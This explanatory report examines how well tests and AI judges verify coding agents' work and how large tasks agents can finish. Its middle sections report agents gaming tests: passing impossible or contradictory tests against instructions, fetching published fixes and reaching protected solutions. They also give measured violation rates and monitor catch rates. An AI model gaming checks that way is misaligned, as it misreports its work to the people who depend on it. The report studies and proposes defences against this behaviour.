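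de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models*, report a more mixed result. They searched for formulas that let a computer simulate physical processes while exactly preserving properties such as conservation. A model proposed the structure of each formula, an ordinary program calculated the numbers in it, and a verifier tested the result.

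| What the model saw of earlier proposals | Accepted by the verifier |
|---|---|
| Full measurements | 55.0% |
| Their structure only | 26.7% |
| Nothing | 16.7% |
| (Random proposals, without a model) | 13.3% |

A record of earlier results therefore seems to have helped a great deal. But repairing a proposal that had just failed worked no better than replacing it. The verifier accepted 20 of 42 repaired proposals (48%) and 25 of 55 fresh ones (45%). Both rates are far above the 16.7% for models given no earlier results, so the fresh proposals probably drew on the record too.

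Both studies found that detailed results from earlier attempts can improve later ones. They differ on whether a failed attempt is worth repairing, perhaps because the faults were of different kinds. In the robot task, one unsafe rule could spoil an otherwise good set, and a small change corrected it. Almost all the formulas that failed at the calculation stage had parts that were incompatible as a whole, so there was no single part to repair. If this explanation is right, a harness should return a local error to the agent for repair, but start again after a fundamental one, with notes on what failed.

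Neither study settles the matter for ordinary coding. de Curtò and de Zarzà caution that their comparison isn't fully causal, because they scheduled the models separately in each condition. Their best formula came from a model that had seen only the structure of earlier proposals. Feedback made acceptable formulas more common, but a search for one exceptional result may benefit from more varied attempts.

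### When the verifier is a language model

Some qualities can't be checked by running a test, so the verifier has to be a model with a list of criteria. A separate evaluator avoids some of an agent's bias towards its own work, but Anthropic found that Claude was a poor tester before its engineers adjusted it.

In early runs of the harness with a planner, a generator and an evaluator, the evaluator found real faults, then concluded that they weren't serious and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed faults that appeared only in unusual cases. Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, looked for judgements that differed from a person's, and rewrote its instructions to correct them.

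The adjusted evaluator found the faults in the game maker described earlier, but it still missed small layout problems, awkward controls and bugs in features it hadn't explored thoroughly. Anthropic doesn't report how often the evaluator accepted bad work or rejected good work, before or after the changes. Without those rates, we can't use the formula for imperfect verifiers to estimate how much the evaluator improved the odds of success.

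Rajasekaran first developed this approach on website design, where there is even less to measure. "Is this design beautiful?" is hard to answer consistently, so the evaluator scored four narrower qualities:

- **Design quality:** whether the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole with a distinct mood.
- **Originality:** whether the page shows deliberate choices instead of templates and common AI habits, such as purple gradients over white cards.
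- **Craft:** whether spacing, contrast and the hierarchy of text are technically sound.
- **Functionality:** whether people can find the main actions and complete tasks without guessing.

The first two criteria counted for more, because Claude already did well on craft and functionality but tended to produce bland designs. Rajasekaran also gave the evaluator examples with detailed scores, so that its judgements would match Rajasekaran's preferences and drift less between rounds. The evaluator used each page in a browser before scoring it and writing a critique. The generator then chose whether to refine the design or try a different one. A run had 5 to 15 rounds and took up to four hours.

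The scores generally rose before levelling off, and some designs changed dramatically. By the ninth round, the generator had produced a polished dark page for a Dutch art museum. In the tenth, it replaced the page with a three-dimensional room with paintings on the walls and doorways to other galleries. Rajasekaran hadn't seen Claude make such a leap in a single pass.

Some of the improvement came from the criteria rather than the feedback. The generator had the criteria in its prompt, and even its first designs, made before any feedback, were noticeably better than designs made without them. The wording of the criteria also affected the style unexpectedly. A phrase about the best designs being "museum quality" made the results look more alike, even though the rubric was meant to reward originality.

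A higher score didn't always mean a better design. Rajasekaran regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one, and the designs tended to become more complicated as the generator responded to criticism. A harness that keeps only the final version can therefore discard the best one. Anthropic doesn't report ratings from other people or a comparison with the same number of rounds without the evaluator. The experiment is good evidence that a rubric can push a model away from its default style towards one person's taste, but it doesn't show that other people would prefer the result.

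## How often is work that passes its checks still wrong?

In the largest comparison of test results with human judgement, which used AI agents from 2024 and 2025, about half of the bug fixes that passed the tests weren't good enough to merge. Some of the rejected fixes worked but were badly written. Work can pass and still be wrong because the tests cover too little, because the agent satisfied them without doing the task, or because the fault is in something no test measures, such as how hard the code will be to change later.

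### What maintainers thought of fixes that passed

In its August 2025 *Research Update*, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent couldn't see the developers' tests, and its work passed them 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 submissions by hand and found that none could be merged without substantial extra work.

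Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so this is weak evidence about the rate. If half of all passing submissions were ready to merge, a sample of four would still include no mergeable ones about 6% of the time. One of the four had a fault in its main function that the tests missed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had problems with documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each one, about a third of the time the original work took.

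The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used a larger sample and better-qualified judges. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for SWE-bench Verified tasks, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 human-written fixes that their projects had already merged. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each fix, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written ones.

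METR divided the models' merge rates by 68% to allow for the maintainers' strictness. After this adjustment, the merge rate averaged 24 percentage points below the pass rate across five models. Without it, the gap was 35 points.

Some rejected fixes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke other code or didn't solve the reported problem. The agents also had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments the way a human developer normally would. METR thinks better prompts could remove many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rate for current models may be quite different.

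Tests can also reject correct work. Dan and colleagues reviewed the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and classed 34 as having insufficient tests, but 141 as having tests that required something missing from the instructions. A pass rate can therefore understate as well as overstate how often the work is correct.

### Tests that check one feature at a time

A program's features may each work alone but fail when combined. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 30 large programming tasks, from a file reader to an operating system. The agent could see tests of individual features, but not a held-out set that combined those features as a user would. The written specification required the features to work both alone and together, so a correct program should pass both sets.

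Agents passed nearly all the visible tests on every task but did much worse on the held-out ones. One agent built a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests. The database could join two tables and could group rows, but it failed when a single query required both.

The gap tended to be larger for larger programs, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points when the reference program had fewer than 10,000 lines and 100 points when it had more than 25,000.

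Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the failures came from features that didn't work together or from unusual cases. So although they call the whole gap "reward hacking", it mainly measures what the visible tests left out.

Human supervision doesn't necessarily close such a gap. The researchers also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under continuous supervision, with a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs used to check it during development. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. It handled valid programs well but accepted many invalid ones, such as a program that defines the same variable twice. The suite used during development contained only valid programs.

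### Passing without doing the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often agents pass tests that honest work can't pass. They changed the tests for existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told the agents to follow the instructions and to stop if they found a faulty test, so every pass meant an agent had disobeyed.

On 349 tasks from SWE-bench that couldn't be passed honestly, GPT-5 passed 76% when one expected result was wrong and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of short programming problems with one wrong expected result. The share of ordinary work that agents fake is probably much lower, but these rates don't measure it.

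Newer models do somewhat better on tests of this kind but still break the rules often. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's reward-hacking rate on impossible coding problems as 37.5%, and 20% when the prompt discouraged reward hacking. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45% and 37.5%.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) audited 3,810 passing runs on ordinary tasks for the same problem. It counted a violation only if the record showed what the agent had done, that the agent had done it knowingly, and that the action affected or was meant to affect the grade. The table gives results for the original version of SWE-Bench Pro.

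| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

A task counted toward a model's violation rate if any of the model's passing attempts at it involved a violation. The rates depend heavily on the benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 Sol had violations on 13% of the tasks compared, and none of the Claude models for which Luo and colleagues report rates exceeded 5%.

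The sharp fall in the latest models' violation rate isn't clear evidence of better behaviour. Most of the violations that disappeared had involved solutions left within the agent's reach, and the researchers hadn't given every model the same access to those solutions or to the internet. The newer models also passed fewer tasks, but that doesn't fully explain the fall, since Fable 5 had a violation rate of 67% even on the 36 tasks that both it and Fable 5.1 passed.

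Internet access can invalidate an experiment even when the researchers aren't studying cheating. In early trials for Liu and Han's comparison of harnesses, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 trials (71%), while Claude models did so in 4 of 445. Among the scored DeepSeek and Qwen trials, 96% of those that fetched the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. Liu and Han discarded all the pass rates from the early trials and cut off network access instead of relying on the prompt to prevent lookups.

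An agent that looks up an answer doesn't always need it. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied published solutions on 351 tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them, about two-thirds. Developers at work may also be glad if an agent finds an existing fix. But a score that includes copied solutions gives little indication of how the agent will do on a problem that nobody has solved yet.

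### Quality that no test measures

A program can pass its tests while becoming steadily harder to extend. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, had 15 agents build programs in stages, with 36 problems and 196 stages in total. At each stage, the agent received new requirements and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation. The researchers measured *verbosity*, the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly long, and *erosion*, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex:

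$$\text{erosion} = \frac{\text{total weight of functions with } C > 10}{\text{total weight of all functions}}, \qquad \text{weight} = C\sqrt{L}$$

Here *C* is the number of independent paths through a function, which grows as the function gains more branches, and *L* is its number of lines. A program has high erosion if most of its decisions are in a few complicated functions.

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages because the agent kept adding branches instead of writing separate functions. The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 in 473 human projects.

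Erosion also rose in 53% of the human projects. It rose about five times faster per step in the agents' code, but that comparison is rough because each agent step added a feature, while a step in a human project may be a small edit.

The share of stages that passed their core tests fell from 65% at the start of a problem to 36% at the end, and the cost per stage more than doubled. Poor structure may have contributed, but later stages may also have been harder, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

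Orlanski and colleagues found that, with three GPT models, a prompt listing bad habits to avoid lowered erosion by 34% to 58%. The code started cleaner, but it usually still got worse from stage to stage, at about the same rate as without the prompt. That prompt, and another that asked for a written plan first, raised costs by 12% on average and slightly lowered the share of stages that passed every test.

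Features can also look finished but do nothing, like the display-only controls in Anthropic's music program. In a task that Dan and colleagues removed from SWE-Bench Pro, the agent had to add a cache, which stores recent results for reuse. The tests checked only how the cache handled errors, so a version that never stored anything passed.

An agent that uses the software as a person would can find some of these faults, but it misses many. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) tested 15 agents on 200 tasks that required finding and fixing bugs in interactive software. The best agent succeeded on 59% of the tasks, and nine succeeded on fewer than half. Nearly all failures came from missing the bug or failing to fix it, and agents rarely broke features that worked. The best agent took 12 minutes and cost $6.41 per task, while the runner-up scored 1.5 points lower and took 102 minutes.

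### Why more optimisation can widen the gap

When an agent repeatedly revises its work against the same tests, the pass rate can rise faster than the share of correct work. Suppose an agent has 100 tasks. On 80, each try has a 50% chance of being right, and on the other 20 the agent can't succeed. Correct work always passes the tests, and each wrong try has a 10% chance of passing.

After one try per task, 46 of 100 tasks pass, and six of those are wrong. If the agent keeps retrying until everything passes, all 100 pass and about 27 are wrong. This can happen without any cheating. As the agent retries, fewer of the remaining tasks are ones it can do properly, so a growing share of the new passes come from errors the tests miss.

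An agent that sees the test results can fit its work to the particular cases in the tests instead of retrying at random. In ImpossibleBench, letting agents submit repeatedly with feedback raised the average pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the rate of forbidden passes from 33% to 38%.

The effect was larger in earlier experiments by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, in which agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. The agents could measure each program in isolation, while the researchers also measured it as part of a full system. The success rate was 26.4 percentage points higher on the agents' measurements than in the full system after ten steps, and 57.8 points higher after 100 steps.

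Automatic selection can also throw away better work. In one SpecBench run, an agent produced a real C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program rejected it in favour of a version that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

On the main SpecBench tasks, longer searches widened the gap in some set-ups and left it fairly level in others. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler. Better tests seem to help when the agent can do the work but doesn't know what is missing, and they may not help when the work is too hard.

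### Which remedies work, and what they cost

Making the tests read-only is easy and prevents the agent from changing them. When Zhong and colleagues tried this, agents still performed well on ordinary tasks, and forbidden passes fell most for models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that had mainly edited the tests. Other forms of cheating remained possible. ExecCritic's frozen tests give the same protection. Dan and colleagues go further by grading each submission in a fresh copy of the environment, so changes outside the submitted code don't count.

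Hiding the tests completely cut forbidden passes to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks because they lost feedback. A sensible compromise is to show the agent some tests and hold back others for the final decision. This requires writing more tests; SpecBench, for example, has 2,783 held-out tests in addition to 1,779 visible ones. The held-out tests also lose their value if the agent keeps seeing their results, because it can then fit its work to them.

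Agents also need an acceptable way to fail. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask for a person, the rate of forbidden passes on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3. It fell much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on ordinary tasks dropped only slightly, so the main drawback is that a person has to spend time responding.

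A repair to the tests or their environment needs checking too. Luo and colleagues closed one route to a hidden solution and confirmed that the recorded violation no longer worked. But one of seven new attempts reached protected material another way. After further repairs to the three tasks they studied, no new attempt reached protected material. On one of those tasks, only one of the three models they tried still passed, in one of its three attempts.

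There is much less direct evidence for Greenblatt's suggestion of using several independent test writers. ExecCritic shows that one separate writer can help if its tests are good enough, but it didn't compare one writer with several. Extra writers based on the same model may also miss the same errors, as repeated checks do.

A human version of this idea is more convincing. When Dan and colleagues rewrote a task's instructions, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task or its solution tried to solve it from the new text. They kept the new instructions only if that engineer's work passed the hidden tests. Their review took 23 engineers a total of 404 hours, or about two hours for each of the 200 tasks that their final audits had flagged.

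Language models can review far more work than people can for the same money, but they miss many violations. The monitors in ImpossibleBench caught 86% to 89% of known violations on short problems, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks, so a person should also review some of the work that a monitor has approved.

METR's studies show that human reviewers find faults that tests miss, though the 68% acceptance rate for human fixes shows that reviewers' judgements vary. Reviewing a random sample takes less work than reviewing everything, but small samples can't establish high reliability. A reviewer who checks 30 random changes and finds no faults can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in ten is faulty. To lower that limit to one in 100, the reviewer would have to check about 300 changes and find no faults.

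## How large a task can agents finish alone when checking is cheap?

Agents have built software that would take a skilled person weeks or months, when they could measure their own progress quickly and cheaply. Some part of the software usually remained broken, and a person had nearly always supplied the tests, an exact specification or the approach. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gives one of the boldest estimates of how large these tasks can be, based partly on very large jobs he ran in his own harness.

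### Greenblatt's estimate

A task is *easy-and-cheap-to-verify* in Greenblatt's sense if writing good enough tests or benchmarks for it isn't hard and running them takes little effort. It also helps if the results make clear what to fix. Many command-line programs with a precise specification qualify. Speeding up the training of a full-sized AI model mostly doesn't, because each check is an expensive experiment. Greenblatt narrows the group further to tasks that need few new ideas, meaning ideas that aren't already on the internet. Writing a faster replacement for an existing program is a typical example.

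Greenblatt estimated that on these narrower tasks, the best public models of 1 March 2026 had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years, assuming a good harness and a budget similar to what a person would cost for the same work. He thought the 90% horizon was much shorter. His 50% estimate is about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks. He had expected a ratio of about four, and now thinks one well above 100 is plausible. Ajeya Cotra of METR, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, puts the February horizon on METR's tasks at about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty times that is six weeks of work, and 100 times is about seven months.

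Part of Greenblatt's evidence comes from two software projects, each of which he thought would take a person 3 to 30 years. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. In one project, they matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects, but their version had bugs and lacked some features. The other looked likely to end up impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its kind. The code quality was low in both. Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing guidance and occasionally reminded the agents of their priorities. He doesn't name the programs or give the cost.

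Only finished tasks count toward a time horizon, and an agent that makes a year's progress on a three-year project hasn't finished it. These two cases are therefore better evidence that agents can keep making progress for a long time than that they have any particular time horizon.

### Two ways that cheap checking helps

Checks that are easy to run help both during training and while the agent works. Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely. This works best when a program can do the scoring. The scores also help companies choose between training methods. While working on a task, the agent can run the checks itself and fix the problems it finds.

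Greenblatt compares three groups of tasks to separate the effect of checks during the work from their effect in training. In the first, the agent can check its own work. In the second, the company can score the result but the agent can't, as with a research question whose answer only the company has. In the third, the result is hard for anyone to check. He thinks performance falls much more from the first group to the second than from the second to the third, which would mean that checks matter more during the work than in training.

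This is his impression, not a measurement. García-Carrasco and colleagues' controller experiments give it some support, because the same models passed more often when they received results from the hidden tests, though they could also submit more than once.

### A C compiler for $20,000

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Nicholas Carlini, describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. They worked for two weeks in early 2026 without internet access. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000.

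The harness restarted each agent with an empty context window as soon as its previous session ended. No agent was in charge. To claim a job, an agent saved a small file named after the job, such as "parse_if_statement.txt". If two agents claimed the same job, git forced the second to choose another. The agents also kept progress notes and, when stuck, lists of failed approaches.

Carlini put most of his own effort into the checks. He found good test suites for compilers, wrote scripts for building open-source programs, watched for mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added stricter automatic checks on every change. Claude would also spend hours running tests instead of making progress, so he gave the agents an option to run a random 1% or 10% of the tests.

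The agents got stuck when they reached the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, because all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work. Carlini then introduced a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault had to involve the files compiled with Claude's compiler, and the test could then narrow down which ones. This let each agent look for a different bug in different files.

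The finished compiler can build Linux for three families of processor, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Carlini also lists what it can't do:

- It can't produce compact enough code for an early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs. The code came to over 60 kilobytes, the limit is 32, and the compiler calls GCC for this stage.
- Its assembler and linker, which carry out the last steps of building a program, were still unreliable, so the demonstration used GCC's.
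- It fails to build some programs.
- The programs it produces are less efficient than GCC's with all of GCC's optimisations turned off.

He tried hard to remove several of these limits, but new features and fixes often broke something else. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues found that a compiler written by the same model, probably this one, accepted invalid programs. According to Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler software LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner concluded that AI is taking over rewriting and translation work, which makes design more important.

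The agents wrote the compiler without Carlini telling them what to do next. But throughout the project he kept improving the feedback they received, and without his GCC test they might have stayed stuck on the kernel.

### Rewriting programs from their behaviour

*MirrorCode* describes a benchmark that needs no such attention during a run. The research organisation Epoch AI developed it with METR. The agent has to rewrite one of 25 existing programs, such as a compression tool, without seeing the original code. It gets the documentation and some example tests, and it can run the original program with any input and observe the output.

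Epoch AI explains that, to pass, the agent's program must produce exactly the same output as the original on every one of hundreds or thousands of tests. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden, so memorising the visible answers doesn't work. Scoring happens in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original, so the agent's program can't simply call it.

The harness gives the agent a command line, an editor and a tool that runs the visible tests, and it compacts the conversation when it gets too long. It has no planner or separate judge, so MirrorCode results mainly measure how far an agent can get with a good specification and tests that are easy to run.

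Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote gotree, a biology toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and would be complete for nearly any user, but the benchmark doesn't count them as complete solutions because they failed on an unusual case in a command for editing dates.

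Larger programs were harder. One attempt ran for 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 56%, and that every model failed on the most complex tasks.

### A game and an operating system

Agents have also built large projects whose quality is harder to measure. For the shooting game mentioned earlier, Yan and colleagues gave Harness-of-Harness only general requirements, and it ran more than 70 loops over several days. They gave each role tools it didn't have in the benchmark tests, including ones for controlling the game engine and for finding or generating artwork. The harness saved every stage in a public project history, so agents could return to a verified version after a serious setback.

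Yan and colleagues describe the result as a complete, playable game with a story, working combat, and polished visuals and sound. The tester's replays and screenshots can show that a weapon fires or a menu opens, but are much weaker evidence of whether the game is enjoyable. The 17 faults that reopened during development suggest the project was hard to keep stable.

In a newer and much larger case, from November 2026, an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that the model coordinated more than 1,000 other agents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days. The system starts on a laptop and has a windowed interface, file storage, an installer, and drivers for the disk, keyboard and network.

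Starting on real hardware is a demanding test because a fault in any of several parts can prevent it. But neither Mediasat nor Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives the cost or lists what doesn't work. Without a list like Carlini's, we can't tell how far the prototype is from everyday use.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The case with the strictest verifier is from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in that language, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

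A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof against the rules of logic. Programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, the mathematics library the proof builds on, ran several checkers and certified the proof within about a day. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

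A proof this long needs that kind of verifier. Suppose that each line independently had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error that the checker missed. The chance that the whole proof was correct would be

$$(1-10^{-6})^{17{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-17}$$

or about 1 in 24 million. No test suite or language-model judge described so far comes close to the accuracy required.

Lean leaves people only to check that the statement at the top of the file is the Riemann hypothesis. It can confirm that the argument proves that statement, but not that the statement is the right one, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains. The two communities certified the statement too.

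Alpöge supplied the approach, starting from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a related result in an easier area of mathematics. Stepanov's proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. In his announcement, which Hot Air's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026) quotes at length, Alpöge writes that he guided the work to the right setting and that Claude then far outpaced him. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* reports that the work took six weeks.

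The release had no readable explanation. A machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge acknowledged that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. Alex Kontorovich, chair of mathematics at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press that the proof would very likely satisfy him because the computer had approved it, but that he didn't understand it yet (*Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026).

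The proof doesn't fit Greenblatt's narrower category because it needed ideas that weren't on the internet. It suggests that an easy, exact check can also help agents make substantial progress on problems that need new ideas, at least when an expert chooses the direction. None of these accounts describes a run without Alpöge's guidance, so we can't tell from them how much the success depended on it.

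Translating a known proof into Lean takes less invention. Mediasat reports that about 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, while an earlier research version of Claude had needed 11 days. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* is clearer about what humans contributed. Mathematicians wrote a detailed blueprint of a proof about the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions, and an AI system called Gauss helped finish the translation in five days. The 24-dimensional case, with more than 200,000 lines, took another two weeks.

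### Long tasks or many short ones?

Cotra of Planned Obsolescence suspects that most software projects lasting many months are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each, much as a school test that takes nearly an hour may consist of 100 half-minute questions. If so, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some agents dividing up the work for others. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months.

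The compiler fits this description well. The agents worked in parallel while the test suite gave them hundreds of separate failures to fix, but they stalled on the kernel because it was a single task. Carlini then found a way to divide it, so on this reading a person did the hardest part of the job.

A time horizon measured on projects that divide easily can't predict how well agents will do on one that doesn't, though someone who needs a compiler may not care whether the work was one long task or a thousand short ones. A colleague of Cotra's has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team of people would need. On that measure, a project of several person-years might count as only a few weeks.

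Cotra gives a hard mathematical conjecture as an example of a task that may really be long, but companies now use many agents at once even on problems like this. Mynet's *Türk matematikçi Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann hipotezini çözdüğünü duyurdu* reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. That is about 100 years of agent time in less than four days. Many of the agents may have been trying different approaches, so this doesn't show that the problem divided neatly into parts.

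### Did the agents remember the software?

Models have probably seen the original code of many programs they are asked to rewrite. C compilers are a standard subject in computer science, and although Claude had no internet access during the project, it could still use what it had learned in training.

Epoch AI screened its programs for signs of memorisation. Agents rewrote several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, which is hard to explain if they relied mainly on memory. Epoch AI still can't rule out that memorisation helped. Greenblatt also reports that some of the very large tasks he had seen agents complete had no solutions on the internet.

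The Riemann proof is the strongest counterexample, since there was no published proof to remember. For ordinary software, agents seem able to do more than recall existing code, but they would probably do worse on an equally large program of an unfamiliar kind.

### What one success can establish

Carlini built one compiler with Opus 4.6, and companies have little reason to publish projects that failed. One success in one attempt is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 5%. Showing that the rate is above 50% would take five successes in a row. Showing that it is above 90% would take 29, which would cost $580,000 at $20,000 per compiler.

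The 29 projects would also have to differ from one another. Greenblatt notes that "reliability" in time horizons mostly reflects some tasks being harder for the agent than others, not random failure on a given task. Building the same compiler 29 times would be little evidence that an agent could build a database or a web browser.

Random failure does seem to matter on longer tasks, though. METR's collection had 19 software tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Such a model would be much more useful to somebody who can run it several times and test the results than to somebody who needs the first attempt to work.

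### The forecast for the end of 2026

Greenblatt expected the 50% horizon on his narrower tasks to reach years to decades by the end of 2026, and progress since then has been in that direction. Opus 4.5 could write a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. A few months later, Opus 4.6 could write one that compiled Linux. By November, Fable 5.2 could produce a working prototype of an entire operating system. Progress in mathematics also beat most forecasts. Understanding AI reports that expert forecasters had given only a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year. It also reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

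The best evidence against the forecast is from July, when Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, still described MirrorCode's hardest tasks as unsolved. Epoch AI believes that MirrorCode's most complex programs would take an engineer months, and an agent with a 50% horizon of years should complete most tasks of that length.

That is not a refutation, because MirrorCode is stricter than Greenblatt's definition in some ways. It requires a perfect match on every test, and its budget is far below what a person would cost. At $50 an hour, the $2,600 that Epoch AI spent on its 19-day run would pay an engineer for 52 hours. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also released stronger models since then.

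Nobody can yet say whether the horizon is a few months, one year or ten years. METR's collection has too few long tasks to measure it. Even for Opus 4.6, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimates of human time are also rough, ranging from 2 to 17 weeks for gotree. A proper test would need perhaps 30 new, precisely specified projects, each of which would take a person at least a year, and a correspondingly large budget. Greenblatt's forecast of a 90% horizon of only hours or days is just as hard to judge, and he expected that horizon to depend heavily on the choice of tasks.

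Whatever the true figure is, it applies only to work that agents can check with little effort. In November 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported tests of six models, including the two in its title, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees.

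## Which tasks still need human steering?

People still have to steer when an agent needs something that neither the task nor a test can provide. The goal may be unclear, or checking may be slow or expensive. The task may need a new idea, a judgement about quality or a choice between priorities. Some tasks also include a step that nobody can undo.

### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents finish real freelance projects without help. Its 240 projects come from 358 freelancers and are worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. They include 3D models, floor plans, animation, audio and data analysis. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with what a professional was paid to produce. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the judges rate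 the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. Its successes were mostly sound effects, logos and other work that starts from a simple prompt. Scale AI, which helped develop the benchmark, found that agents did badly with complex editing and precise briefs. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1, 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. At 41.3%, an agent still falls short on about 141 of the 240 projects.

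Part of the rise probably came from better harnesses. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety added a critic, a separate agent that opened the worker agent's files and compared them with the brief. The worker revised its project until the critic accepted it or the budget of $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5 ran out. The Center found that this helped but doesn't report by how much.

The agents' success rate didn't fall as the time a professional would need for a project went up. Transcribing music and testing a real-time game are quick for a skilled person, but the agents failed at both. Yet they took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would have taken a person hours. A time horizon therefore can't show which of these projects need a person, and it is more useful to ask what each one lacks.

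### When the goal is unclear

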